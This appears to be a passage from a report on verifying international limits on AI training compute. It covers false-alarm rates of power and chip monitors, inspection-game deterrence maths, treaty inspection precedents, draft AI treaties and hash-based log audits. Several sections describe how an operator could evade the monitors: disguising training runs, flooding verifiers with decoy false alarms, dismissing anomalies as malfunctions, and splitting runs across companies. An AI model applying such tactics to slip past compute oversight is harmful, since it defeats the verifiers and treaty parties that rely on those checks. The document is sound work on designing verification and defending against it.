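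The simulated facility meter described by Kimpson and colleagues did far better. Its target was one false alarm per 1,000 days, and it raised three in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. This is consistent with the target, but also with one every 230 days. Part of the difference is because the site has only one such meter, and the rest is because the meter accumulates evidence before sounding an alarm.

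### Pooling alarms over time and across chips

A simple way to pool evidence over time is to require several flags close together, such as three windows out of five in Kimpson's monitor. If a classifier wrongly flags 3.06 per cent of windows independently, this rule would wrongly flag about one group of five in 3,700. It would almost always detect undisguised training, which has 98.9 per cent of its windows flagged. But the rule makes well-disguised training harder to detect. If the classifier flags only 43 per cent of a disguised run's windows, the chance of getting at least three flags out of five is 37 per cent.

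The facility monitor multiplies the evidence values from successive recordings and raises an alarm if the product passes 1,000. If the recordings are independent, the chance that an honest site ever triggers an alarm is at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches.

During permitted work the product usually shrinks, typically by a factor of about 10²⁴ over a day. A training run that began on the second day would have to reverse that fall before it could trigger the alarm, so the verifier has to restart the calculation regularly. With a daily restart, the expected rate is the one false alarm per 1,000 days given above.

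Pooling across chips works because a large training run occupies many accelerators at once, while independent errors are scattered. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent, the verifier would expect about 3,060 of the example site's 100,000 accelerators to be flagged at any moment, and random variation would usually keep the number within about 110 of that. Training on 1,000 accelerators would add about 960 flags, far more than random variation would explain, even though any single flag would be weak evidence.

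Both kinds of pooling remove random errors but can make systematic ones worse. A permitted load whose rhythm resembles training would raise the facility monitor's product with every recording and could set off the alarm within half an hour. A popular service that the chip classifier misclassifies as training could add thousands of flags at once. Kimpson and colleagues warn that false alarms at a real facility may be correlated, for example because a background load persists for weeks, and advise verifiers to calibrate the monitor on each site's readings.

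### When cheating does not pay

The verifier doesn't have to catch every violation if the risk of being caught is enough to deter the operator. Let G be the operator's gain from an undetected violation, L its loss if caught, and p the chance of being caught. Cheating does not pay if the expected loss exceeds the expected gain:

p × L > (1 − p) × G, which is the same as p > G ÷ (G + L)

To deter an operator, the probability of detection, p, must exceed 20 per cent if the loss is four times the gain, 50 per cent if the two are equal, and 90 per cent if the gain is nine times the loss. The three-check chain has an 85 per cent probability of detection, so it would deter an operator unless the gain was more than about five and a half times the loss.

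Here p is the chance that the operator suffers the loss for the violation as a whole, so it depends on every step from detection to penalty. If only half of all findings lead to a penalty, an 85 per cent detection rate gives a p of about 42 per cent. If the violation takes many jobs, each job raises p.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) applies this condition to hidden AI computing, taking it from *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter in Avenhaus and Canty's book on verification. The condition depends on how the operator sees the risks and rewards. An operator who expects great benefits from a frontier model is more likely to cheat, so Parshall advises the verifier to aim for a higher detection rate. G and L are both hard to estimate for a state that believes its security depends on the model.

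The formula also assumes that an operator who is caught loses the gain. If the operator could keep the forbidden model, it would have G whether or not it was caught, and the condition would become p > G ÷ L. With a loss four times the gain, the required chance of detection would rise from 20 to 25 per cent. With a loss smaller than the gain, no detection rate would be high enough to deter the operator. A penalty therefore deters less if it leaves the operator with the trained weights.

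False alarms weaken deterrence too, because they make honesty more expensive. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, adds the expected cost of false alarms to an honest party. In the notation used here, his condition is:

p > (G + expected cost of false alarms) ÷ (G + L)

Suppose the loss from being caught is again four times the gain from cheating, and an honest operator expects to lose half that gain to false alarms. The required chance of being caught then rises from 20 to 30 per cent. Three inspections a day could easily cause losses on that scale.

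### Inspection games

So far p has been fixed, but the operator and the verifier each adapt to what they expect from the other. An inspection game is a mathematical model of a contest between an inspector with limited resources and a party that may gain by breaking a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms-control studies of the 1960s and surveys its later use in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. An earlier version, *Inspection Games* (1995), presents inspection as an extension of an ordinary statistical test, where the data don't depend on how the test works, to cases where the inspected party chooses what to do with the test in mind.

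Avenhaus illustrates the idea with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If inspectors checked everyone, nobody would travel without a ticket and the checks would bring in no fines. If they checked nobody, passengers would have no reason to pay. The model therefore settles at a point where both sides act partly at random:

chance of a check = fare ÷ fine

share of passengers without a ticket = cost of a check ÷ fine

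In an invented example with a €3 fare, a €60 fine and a cost of €1.50 per check, inspectors would check 5 per cent of passengers, and 2.5 per cent of passengers would travel without a ticket. A higher fine would reduce both figures. A higher fare would require more checks but would not change the share of passengers who cheat.

The model predicts that fines will just cover the cost of the checks, but in 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half of it. Avenhaus suggests that the checks were not truly random, because habitual fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away. An AI operator who learned the inspectors' habits could also avoid being caught.

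A transport company can tolerate a few fare-dodgers, but a treaty is meant to prevent all violations. Avenhaus shows that full prevention is impossible in a simple version of the game, in which false alarms occur and the inspector secretly chooses whether to verify. If the state always complied, verification would produce only false alarms, so the inspector would stop verifying, and then the state would have a reason to cheat.

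The result changes if the inspector always verifies and credibly announces the false-alarm rate it has chosen. Accepting more false alarms means missing fewer violations, so at some rate the state does at least as well by complying as by cheating. The lowest such rate is best for the inspector, because the state would cheat at a lower one, and a higher one would add false alarms without deterring any more violations. This rate determines the threshold in theory, but in practice the verifier would want a margin above it, because at exactly that rate the state is indifferent between complying and cheating, and the verifier can only guess the state's gains and losses.

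Such an announcement gives the operator the odds of a check but not its time or target. The verifier must also be able to keep its promise. In an abstract for a talk on games with a limited number of inspections, von Stengel notes that an inspector's commitment can induce legal behaviour only as long as inspections remain. If a treaty allowed 20 inspections a year and the verifier used the last one in November, the operator could violate the treaty in December without risking an inspection that month.

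### Covert adversaries

Cryptographers have developed a similar idea. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) study parties who compute a result together without revealing their private data. Earlier work mostly assumed either that everyone follows the procedure, which is often too trusting, or that a party may do anything at all, which takes a lot of computation to protect against. Aumann and Lindell add the covert adversary, who may cheat but fears being caught. Shavit's proposal assumes the same kind of adversary.

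Their central quantity is the deterrence factor, ε. If a strategy would let a party cheat successfully with some probability, the others must catch that party with at least ε times that probability. One of their methods achieves this through random checks. One party prepares several scrambled copies of the computation, and the other opens all but one to see whether they are correct. A cheat who corrupts a single copy succeeds only if that copy happens to be the one left unopened. A second parameter, the number of pieces into which each item of private data is split, also affects the result:

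ε = (1 − 1 ÷ copies) × (1 − 2 ÷ 2^pieces)

With three copies and three pieces, ε is one half, and with ten of each it is about nine tenths. Catching a cheat half the time therefore takes far fewer copies and pieces than catching nearly every one. If the loss from being caught is larger than the gain, a one-half chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating.

A party can still cheat under this guarantee, and one who isn't caught may learn the others' secrets or alter the result. Aumann and Lindell also define a stronger version, in which a party caught cheating learns nothing. They compare the weaker version to letting a bank robber keep the money after being caught. Letting an operator keep a forbidden model after being caught is the same problem.

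Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, applies the model to rival states. A state that cheats covertly fails if it is exposed even once, whereas an openly hostile one can attack the system as often as it likes. The verifier can therefore combine several imperfect checks against covert cheating, including random samples of records that the operator has already committed to. Cankaya concedes that a state could practise on a secret copy of the system and use only the attacks that worked, though it would still have to defeat every layer at once each time it cheated. The model is least useful for a state that expects to gain so much that exposure would hardly matter, because L is then small compared with G.

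### Why some checks must be random

If alarms were the only trigger for audits and inspections, an operator whose disguise never set off the monitor would never be caught.

The verifier at the example site could also audit a random 1 per cent of the jobs that raise no alarm, and send inspectors whenever an audit finds a problem. This would add about 100 audits a day to the 307 that follow alarms. Each hidden job would then have a 0.86 per cent chance of leading to a finding (1 per cent × 95 per cent × 90 per cent). If the operator hid one job every day, the chance of being caught would pass 20 per cent after 26 days and reach 96 per cent within a year. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would need more than 10,000 average-sized jobs, and random audits would have a negligible chance of missing them all.

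Random checks are unlikely to catch a violation that happens only once. A single hidden job would still have more than a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection. Random checks also fail to detect a forged record that misleads every auditor in the same way, no matter how often the verifier repeats the audit.

Random audits take a long time to produce a precise estimate of what the monitor misses. If 300 accurate audits of unflagged jobs find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such jobs are forbidden. At the example site, nearly 100 forbidden jobs a day could still go unflagged. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 is forbidden would take about 30,000 clean audits, or 300 days at 100 audits a day.

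A sensible verifier would spend most audits on alarms, because they point to likelier targets. It would also reserve a fixed share of audits for random checks, so that these continue even in a week with many alarms.

### How many items to check

The number of random checks depends mainly on how many irregular items there are to find. Suppose d of N chips are irregular and inspectors check n of them. Each irregular chip escapes with probability 1 − n ÷ N, so all of them escape with a probability of roughly (1 − n ÷ N)^d. If the verifier accepts a chance β of missing them all, the number of checks is:

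n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/d))

For a site with 100,000 chips, this gives:

| Irregular chips | Checks for 90% detection | Checks for 95% detection | Checks for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 230 | 300 | 460 |
| 100 | 2,280 | 2,950 | 4,500 |
| 10 | 20,600 | 25,900 | 36,900 |
| 1 | 90,000 | 95,000 | 99,000 |

The number of checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one irregular chip is about three divided by the share of chips that are irregular. The size of the site hardly matters if that share stays the same. It takes about 300 checks whether 1,000 out of 100,000 chips are irregular or 100,000 out of ten million.

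These numbers are right only if an inspector always recognises an irregular chip. If inspectors recognise only 90 per cent of them, the verifier needs about 11 per cent more checks. In Shavit's plan, chips save evidence of their work at random moments. A chip in a forbidden run has about a 95 per cent chance of having saved something in the past month, so the correction is small.

An operator might try to avoid detection by using fewer irregular chips for longer. Shavit calculates that this lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent, because with half as many chips the run takes twice as long, and inspectors have twice as many opportunities to find each chip. Dividing the run among several companies would help the operator more, if the verifier checks only one of them. Shavit proposes treating all the companies as one large operator and sampling from their combined stock, which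 takes many more checks.

Parshall applies similar arithmetic to whole buildings. About 235,000 sites in the United States could each hide a 16-chip cluster behind their normal electricity use. A hidden run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 130 such clusters to finish within two years. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would find at least one of them with 95 per cent probability, if inspectors always detected a cluster when they visited its site. A run one tenth that size would need about 13 clusters, and finding at least one with the same probability would take about 24,000 inspections a year.

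Parshall also finds that the detection target affects the number of inspections less than the size of the run does. Compared with a 95 per cent target, a 90 per cent target requires about a fifth fewer inspections, and a 99 per cent target requires about 1.4 times as many.

The verifier can check some items with higher probability than others. Avenhaus reports that inspectors should check categories more heavily where violations are more profitable, and that violations will tend to concentrate in those categories too. At a data centre, this might mean sampling more often from the largest jobs or the racks with the fastest connections.

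### Hiding among the false alarms

With 306 false alarms for every true one, an operator caught by the monitor can claim that this alarm is false too. Cankaya considers this a serious weakness. The verifier cannot tell from a technical mismatch alone whether the cause was cheating, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray or a bug in its own software. The threat of detection deters less if the operator can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation.

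Part of Cankaya's answer is to test the system before use and record its typical false alarms and their causes, so that any excess counts as evidence. This works better after the audit than at the monitor. The monitor's daily total of 306 alarms varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 17, so the verifier would need more than seven years to establish that one extra alarm a day was not chance. After the audit, only about three false flags a day remain, and the verifier could detect one extra a day within about a month. The objection is strong against a monitor used alone but much weaker once each alarm leads to an audit. It becomes somewhat stronger again if the site's permitted work keeps changing, because the verifier then has no stable rate to compare against.

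An operator could also create false alarms on purpose. Kimpson and colleagues left imitation training out of their tests, reasoning that an operator gains nothing by manufacturing evidence of what it is trying to hide. This is true only if the verifier can follow up every alarm. Suppose the example site's verifier can make only 100 audits a day and chooses them at random from the 307 alarms. Each forbidden job then has about a 28 per cent chance of leading to a finding. If the operator doubles the false alarms by running permitted jobs that resemble training, the chance falls to 14 per cent, which is below the 20 per cent needed to deter a one-off violation in the earlier example. The verifier could respond by making the operator pay for extra audits above an agreed number of alarms, or by requiring it to change the jobs that cause them.

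Cankaya also proposes that the two sides agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, which must end by attributing each anomaly to either error or malice. Cankaya does not specify the steps, but asks what verifiers could borrow from existing procedures for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

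## From alarm to inspection: the steps and who decides

Existing treaties contain the kind of procedures Cankaya is looking for. Under the nuclear test ban, the chemical weapons ban and the nuclear safeguards system, a suspicion normally leads to questions first, and to an inspection only if the answers are unsatisfactory. The treaties differ most in who can order the inspection.

### Five steps

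A verifier at the example site could deal with an alarm in five steps. The deadlines in this table are assumptions.

| Step | Cost | What it can settle | Deadline | What moves the case to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the sensor | Minutes of a technician's time | Whether the instrument is faulty or its baseline out of date | 1 hour | The sensor works, or nobody can test it |
| Ask the operator | A few hours of staff time on each side | Whether there is an innocent explanation that the verifier can confirm | 12 hours | No answer, or one the verifier cannot confirm |
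| Compare other monitors | Analysts' time, if the monitors are already in place | Whether only one instrument shows the signal | 6 hours, while waiting for the operator | Another monitor agrees, or none could have detected the activity |
| Audit the records | Days of auditors' time, trusted computers, some exposure of secrets | Whether the recorded work was permitted and accounts for the chips' time | 1 day to hand over the records, 3 days in all | Records are missing or false, or chip time is unexplained |
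| Inspect | Travel, escorts, disruption, more exposure of secrets | Whether hardware, cabling and seals are as declared | Arrival within 1 day of the order | The inspectors' findings go to whoever judges breaches |

The verifier can test the sensor on a known training run. If the sensor is faulty, the alarm is not evidence of a violation, but the sensor may have missed real violations since the fault began, so auditors should sample the records from that period. A broken seal or altered wiring suggests tampering, so the verifier should skip the other steps and inspect.

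Asking a question takes little effort, but it warns the operator, so the verifier should at the same time order the operator to preserve all relevant records. Even a false answer helps, because it gives the auditors a specific claim to test. The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* gives a state 48 hours to answer another state's question, while the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article allows ten days. At a data centre, the software that assigns jobs normally records which job ran on which chip, so 12 hours should be enough for a first answer.

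The verifier can compare readings from other monitors in the meantime without the operator noticing. The test-ban treaty's sensor network similarly combines four kinds of station, which detect shocks in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive traces. An earthquake can look like an explosion on a seismograph, but it does not release the radioactive products of a nuclear blast. A second monitor that shows nothing clears the operator only if it would have reacted to the suspected work. A meter for the whole building, for example, would not register training on a single chip.

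Audits are the first step that exposes much confidential material. They can also improve the monitors. Scher and Thiergart note that even temporary access to an operator's code would provide correctly labelled examples of the site's work, which would make later work easier to classify from power readings.

The three steps before an audit reduce the number of false alarms that reach the auditors. Suppose, optimistically, that they clear nine tenths of the example site's 306 daily false alarms and never clear the true one. The auditors would then have about 32 cases a day and, with the error rates assumed earlier, would send about 1.2 of them to inspectors. Three quarters of those would be real violations, compared with 23 per cent if every alarm went straight to an audit.

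The more chips an alarm covers, the shorter the deadlines must be. At full theoretical speed, 1,000 H100s would need about 12 days for a training run of 10²⁴ operations, but 100,000 would need less than three hours. No series of questions and audits can be completed in three hours, so for the largest jobs the verifier needs the power to pause the work while it investigates. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, lets its technical body pause training it monitors if the model shows worrying capabilities or behaviour. A pause is expensive for an honest operator, though, so the verifier might reserve it for large jobs that remain unexplained after the three earlier steps.

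### The test-ban talks of 1963

A dispute over inspections can prevent an agreement. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted a yearly quota of inspections to investigate unclear signals. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three, and the Americans asked for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

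In March 1963, *Towards a Test Ban* in The Harvard Crimson described how the United States had reduced the number of inspections it sought from between 10 and 12 to 10 and then to seven within weeks. Khrushchev thought more than three amounted to spying, according to *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of the U.S. State Department's official history. The two sides also disagreed about what the United States had already offered. After two informal conversations without an interpreter, Soviet officials believed that it would accept two to four inspections a year, but the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted that he had mentioned eight to ten.

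Technical talks did not resolve the dispute. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the negotiations describes ten meetings in January 1963. The parties exchanged lists of seismic stations and measurements of background noise before the Soviet side ended the talks. In April, a newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put a new Western offer at about 30 inspections in all, or slightly more than four a year, though officials would not confirm a number. In July, Khrushchev refused to allow any. The treaty that followed banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

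Daley points out that the figures of three and seven inspections were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. Better sensors could still have made each inspection more likely to find a secret test. Suppose one of 100 unclear signals a year was a secret test. Three inspections chosen at random would have a 3 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 7 per cent chance. If better sensors reduced the unclear signals to 20, three inspections would have a 15 per cent chance, so the sensors would help more than four extra inspections.

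The negotiators did discuss better sensors. Scientists from both countries supported the idea of automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", but President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought inspections would still be necessary because little was known about earthquakes in the Soviet Union. A verifier using a power monitor has the same problem if they know little about the data centre's permitted work. Daley also warns that better analysis can make an agreement harder to reach, because it reveals more secrets, as well as more evidence of violations, from the same data.

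### A vote or an accusation

The Soviet Union had also demanded a veto over any inspection, and it objected to putting one administrator in charge of the detection system. The 1996 test-ban treaty left the decision to a vote. Its secretariat collects and analyses data from the sensor network but cannot order an inspection. A state has to request one, using evidence from the network, its own intelligence or both. The suspected state then has up to 72 hours to explain itself, and the treaty's Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of the request. At least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour. The inspectors must reach the country within six days of the request.

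An inspection needs the Council's approval to start but not to continue. The team sends a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of the Council votes to stop it. Nobody knows how well this would work, because the treaty has not entered into force and the Council has never voted.

Some of the evidence at a data centre would be gone after six days. A new job overwrites a chip's memory within moments, whereas traces of an underground explosion can last for weeks. Inspectors who arrived that late would have to rely on hardware, staff and whatever records the operator had already committed to.

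The Chemical Weapons Convention makes it much easier to start an inspection. Any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council's members vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. To discourage abuse, the Council can consider making the accuser pay for an unjustified inspection.

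Yet no state had used this right by July 2025, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the OPCW, the organisation that implements the convention. The convention took effect in 1997, and there have been suspicions of violations since then. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) cites researchers who documented at least 336 chemical attacks during the Syrian civil war, some of them before Syria joined the convention in 2013.

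Member states instead asked the OPCW for ad hoc missions, in Syria and elsewhere. Having a stronger right may have made these missions easier to arrange, but this cannot be proven from the record. The record does show that a low legal barrier is not enough to make governments accuse one another.

Disuse also makes it harder to stay ready. The OPCW still trains inspectors for challenge inspections, but 51 of the 193 member states had not told it where inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had given it no information about radio frequencies for the team. An AI verifier that promised to arrive within a day would need these arrangements in place before the first alarm.

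### A request from the secretariat

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can seek a "special inspection" when it considers a state's information inadequate, even if no state has made an accusation. By November 2010 it had attempted only two, as its former head of safeguards explains in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* (Heinonen 2010).

In April 1992, Romania's new government itself asked for an inspection. It had discovered secret research on nuclear fuel done under the old regime, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992).

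The other was in North Korea, and it failed. In 1992, inspectors found discrepancies between the country's declaration and their own measurements. According to the IAEA, months of questions, discussion and analysis resolved some minor discrepancies but not the major ones. On 9 February 1993, the agency's director general asked for more information and access to two additional sites. The agency's board declared this access "essential and urgent" on 25 February, according to a United Nations document. North Korea refused, and on 1 April the board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement.

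A neutral body can therefore order an inspection and be refused entry. In North Korea's case, the order still helped because it turned a technical disagreement into an open refusal, and the board reached its finding 51 days after the request. An AI agreement could speed this up by treating a refusal or a missed deadline as a breach in itself. It could also set a deadline for the earlier discussions, which in that case had lasted more than half a year.

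A secretariat can also be too cautious to use its powers. Heinonen explains that the IAEA's board had limited special inspections to "rare occasions", and that some people came to see them as an option that nobody would ever need. He thought a special inspection should follow whenever talks reach an impasse, and that talks with Syria had reached one. The agency had found uranium particles there at a site that Israel reportedly bombed in 2007, and the government was reluctant to allow access.

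### Automatic triggers

An agreement could avoid the problem of reluctant states and officials by making some inspections automatic. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose this in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, after analysing a database of arms control treaties from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. Their article came out of a two-day research event in April 2026.

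The database covers 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two parties, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of the mechanisms. In treaties with more than two parties, an international institution did the inspecting in 47 per cent. Institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other did. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate, with continuous monitoring as the main check and inspections to follow up anomalies.

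A second team at the event, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, used the same 99 mechanisms but counted 31 agreements instead of 33. *Who Watches?* found that institutions were responsible for nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, but only 21 per cent of all mechanisms. This suggests that negotiators prefer a neutral inspector when one state accuses another. Both analyses count what treaties provide for, so they cannot show which arrangements worked.

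Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that certain anomalies in computing should trigger a challenge inspection without any state having to request it. They argue that states tend not to demand inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. They give no figures for this, and there are none in the chemical weapons record. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody can compare suspects with and without powerful allies.

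An automatic rule has other advantages. It treats strong and weak states alike, and an inspection is less insulting if everyone knows that a formula triggered it. The rule also makes the verifier's threat to inspect more credible, which deters cheating in the inspection games described earlier. An operator has less reason to fear an alarm if it expects diplomats to argue for months about whether to inspect.

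The main objection is that false alarms would lead to needless inspections. Even if the three steps before an audit cleared nine tenths of the false alarms and an audit checked the rest, an honest operator at the example site would face about 110 needless inspections a year. If a second audit also had to find a problem before an inspection, and the two audits erred independently, that number would fall to about one a year, but the share of audited violations that led to an inspection would fall from 95 to 90 per cent.

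An automatic rule is also open to manipulation. A rival state could rent computers at a competitor's site through a front company and run permitted work that resembles training, to trigger an inspection there. An operator could run similar work to use up a yearly quota of inspections. A cheat can also learn from a fixed threshold how much activity will escape attention, and a formula cannot account for a known battery fault or a political crisis in which a sudden inspection might look like a provocation.

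Most of these objections are much weaker if an alarm automatically triggers only the less demanding steps. Two failed audits could then automatically trigger an inspection, unless a large majority of member states stopped it within 12 hours, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. No state would have to make an accusation, and governments could still prevent an absurd inspection.

Inspectors could also be stationed permanently at declared sites, so that nobody has to order a visit. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the American inspections in Russia lasted thirteen years.

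### What the draft AI agreements propose

Draft AI treaties borrow from the same agreements. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) takes some of its principles from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. MIRI's more detailed draft also models its challenge inspections on the convention, but makes them much harder to start. An inspection would require credible information about dangerous AI activity and the consensus of an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, the same veto the Soviet Union wanted in 1961.

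If the Council approves an inspection, the suspected state must provide access within 24 hours. During that time, other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, and no party has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. That limit would be far too low to follow up alarms at the example site, but the draft separately gives inspectors continuing access to declared data centres, so the limit would matter mainly for suspected sites outside that system.

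The draft gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge another state's concern and five days to clarify it. The comparable limit in the Chemical Weapons Convention is ten days, and the draft's is shorter because digital developments spread quickly. Five days may still be too long. If the Council waited for the clarification and then allowed 24 hours for access, 1,000 H100s could complete about half of a 10²⁴-operation run in that time, the largest new training run that the draft normally permits. The Council's deliberations, which have no deadline, would add to the delay.

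*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* compensates for the veto by having the United States and China each run an independent verification effort and by giving both countries all the technical body's information. It also permits states to sabotage or attack AI facilities as a last resort if there is credible evidence of a serious violation. The drafters hope the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling before they do this. A veto is risky in this system because a state that cannot get an inspection may act on an unresolved alarm, and most alarms are false.

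Daley analyzes a hypothetical arrangement that falls between a veto and an automatic rule. A secretariat run jointly by the United States and China would compare records of chip use with other evidence and request access when something seemed wrong. The two countries would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. Without that agreement, the secretariat, like the IAEA in 1993, would have the right to request access but could not be sure what would follow a refusal.

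### One alarm at the example site

Suppose at 02:00 on a Monday, the monitor flags a job on 1,000 accelerators as training. The agreement uses the rule suggested above, in which two failed audits trigger an inspection unless member states stop it. The times and results in this example are assumptions.

By 03:00, the verifier has run a known training workload on a spare accelerator and confirmed that the sensor works. The verifier asks the operator for an explanation and orders it to preserve the job's records. By 09:00, analysts have found that the building's power demand began to rise and fall about once a second when the job started, and that the accelerators are exchanging a lot of data. Both signs are consistent with training, but also with inference on a model too large for one chip.

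At 11:00, the operator replies that it is running an approved model on a large set of test questions. This could explain the cycle in the power demand, but no monitor can confirm it, so the case goes to the auditors.

The operator hands over the records by 11:00 on Tuesday, and the auditors finish at 11:00 on Thursday. Their rerun of a sample of the work matches the recorded answers, but the recorded work explains only 60 per cent of the chips' time. A second team reaches the same result by 23:00. If the records had accounted for the chips' time, the verifier would have closed the case and added this kind of job to the monitor's baseline.

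The verifier now notifies the operator and the member states of an inspection. Too few states object by 11:00 on Friday to block it, and the inspectors arrive at 14:00, four and a half days after the alarm. If the accelerators were H100s and spent the unexplained 40 per cent of their time on training at full theoretical speed, they could have completed about 1.5 × 10²³ operations since the alarm. That is 15 per cent of the MIRI draft's limit for training a new model, but it exceeds the limit of 10²³ for further training of an existing one.

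The verifier could have prevented this by pausing the job on Monday morning, when it could not confirm the operator's explanation. But if the explanation had been true, an honest operator would have lost the use of 1,000 accelerators for three days.

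## Checking records by re-running a sample of the work

The auditors in the last example worked from the operator's own records. Even an honest operator has good reason to keep such records private, because they contain customers' questions, code and sometimes the model itself. So when the operator and the verifier distrust each other, the operator has to commit to the records before any alarm, and the log audit has to check them without letting the verifier read them.

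In a 2026 working draft, Cankaya designed such an audit for rival states. Equipment captures evidence of all the work at a site, and the two sides later check a random sample. Cankaya intends the design to fit existing data centres and to cost less than 10 per cent, ideally less than 1 per cent, of the price of the hardware it monitors.

### From the tap to the verdict

Suppose a customer sends a question to a model at the example site. The question enters and the answer leaves through the same network link. A tap on this link copies the traffic without interrupting it and turns each group of data packets into a hash. The tap's circuits do nothing else, and nobody can reprogram them. They process questions, answers and file transfers in the same way.

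These hashes are the commitments. Both sides store them, but only the operator keeps the traffic, or whatever it needs to regenerate the traffic exactly. The operator also writes a manifest, a list of what each stretch of hashes represents. One stretch might be the answer to a particular request, and the next a file download. The verifier doesn't have to trust the manifest, because a false entry would fail if the verifier checked it.

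The operator has to be sure that a tap supplied by the verifier sends out only hashes. A splitter on the tap's output fibre therefore gives the operator the same signal as the verifier, and the operator recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic. A corrupt tap might still hide a message in the timing or brightness of its light pulses, so the operator's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and sends it out again at a different time. A second splitter returns a copy to the verifier's device, which confirms that the operator changed nothing else. Both sides have to trust only simple parts without computer chips, such as splitters made of fused glass fibres, which either side can examine under a microscope.

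Later, the verifier names a random sample of hashes through a link that carries data in only one direction. The operator must feed the matching records into a sealed auditing environment in its own building. The environment contains at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, each built from different hardware and software. Each cluster confirms that the records match the hashes, reassembles the question and answer, and runs the model again to see whether it gives the same answer. It also checks whether the work was inference on an approved model for a permitted purpose.

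A result leaves the environment only if the clusters agree on it. If they find nothing suspicious, the result might contain only the hashes they checked. Otherwise, it could identify the hashes of the suspicious records. The operator also sees every result.

The operator fails the check if a record is missing or doesn't match its hash. If the rerun gives a different answer, or the clusters disagree, the two sides have to investigate. Each disagreement reveals one bit of information, so a dishonest verifier could cause disagreements on purpose. Cankaya therefore suggests agreeing on a maximum rate of faults.

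According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, taps are meant to stop the operator from getting the results of forbidden work out of the building unnoticed. They do not directly prevent the work itself.

### Why a small sample is enough

Suppose the auditing environment has 1 per cent of the site's computing power, and replaying a computation takes ten times as much computing as the original run. The environment can then check one computation in 1,000, so a cheat would be caught after about 1,000 false entries on average. The chance of detection is 63 per cent after 1,000 false entries and 95 per cent after 3,000.

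How much a cheat could achieve with 1,000 false entries depends on the size of each entry. If every job at the example site is one entry, the environment checks ten of the 10,000 jobs a day. An operator that hid one forbidden job every day would have a 69 per cent chance of going undetected for a year.

Smaller entries make the audit much stronger. Cankaya suggests checking individual forward passes instead of whole jobs or conversations. If each entry covers one second of work by one accelerator, a job that takes ten accelerator-days has 864,000 entries, and the environment checks about 860 of them. If the whole job is false, the operator is almost certain to be caught. On H100s, 1,000 false entries contain about 10¹⁸ operations, a ten-millionth of a training run of 10²⁵ operations.

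As with random checks of chips, the number of checks needed for a given level of confidence does not increase with the size of the site. The environment in this example would make about 8.6 million checks a day, which is possible only because no person has to read the records.

The calculation requires a maximum size for each entry. If the operator could record a month of training as one entry, that entry would have only a one in 1,000 chance of being checked. The verifier must also choose the sample after receiving the hashes, so that the operator can't falsify only the entries that won't be checked.

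### Who has to trust the replay machine

Cankaya's three clusters are one answer to who should control the replay. Other arrangements give the verifier different evidence and expose different secrets.

| Method | What the verifier can check | What might leak |
|---|---|---|
| Replay on the verifier's machine | The whole program, including whether it trains a model | Training methods, code, customers' questions |
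| Replay on the operator's machine | The size of the inputs and outputs, and the time taken | Very little |
| Replay on three machines that must agree | The whole program, through an agreed report | One bit per deliberate fault, or more if a machine has a hidden way to send signals |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whatever statement the operator proves | Often the model's architecture |

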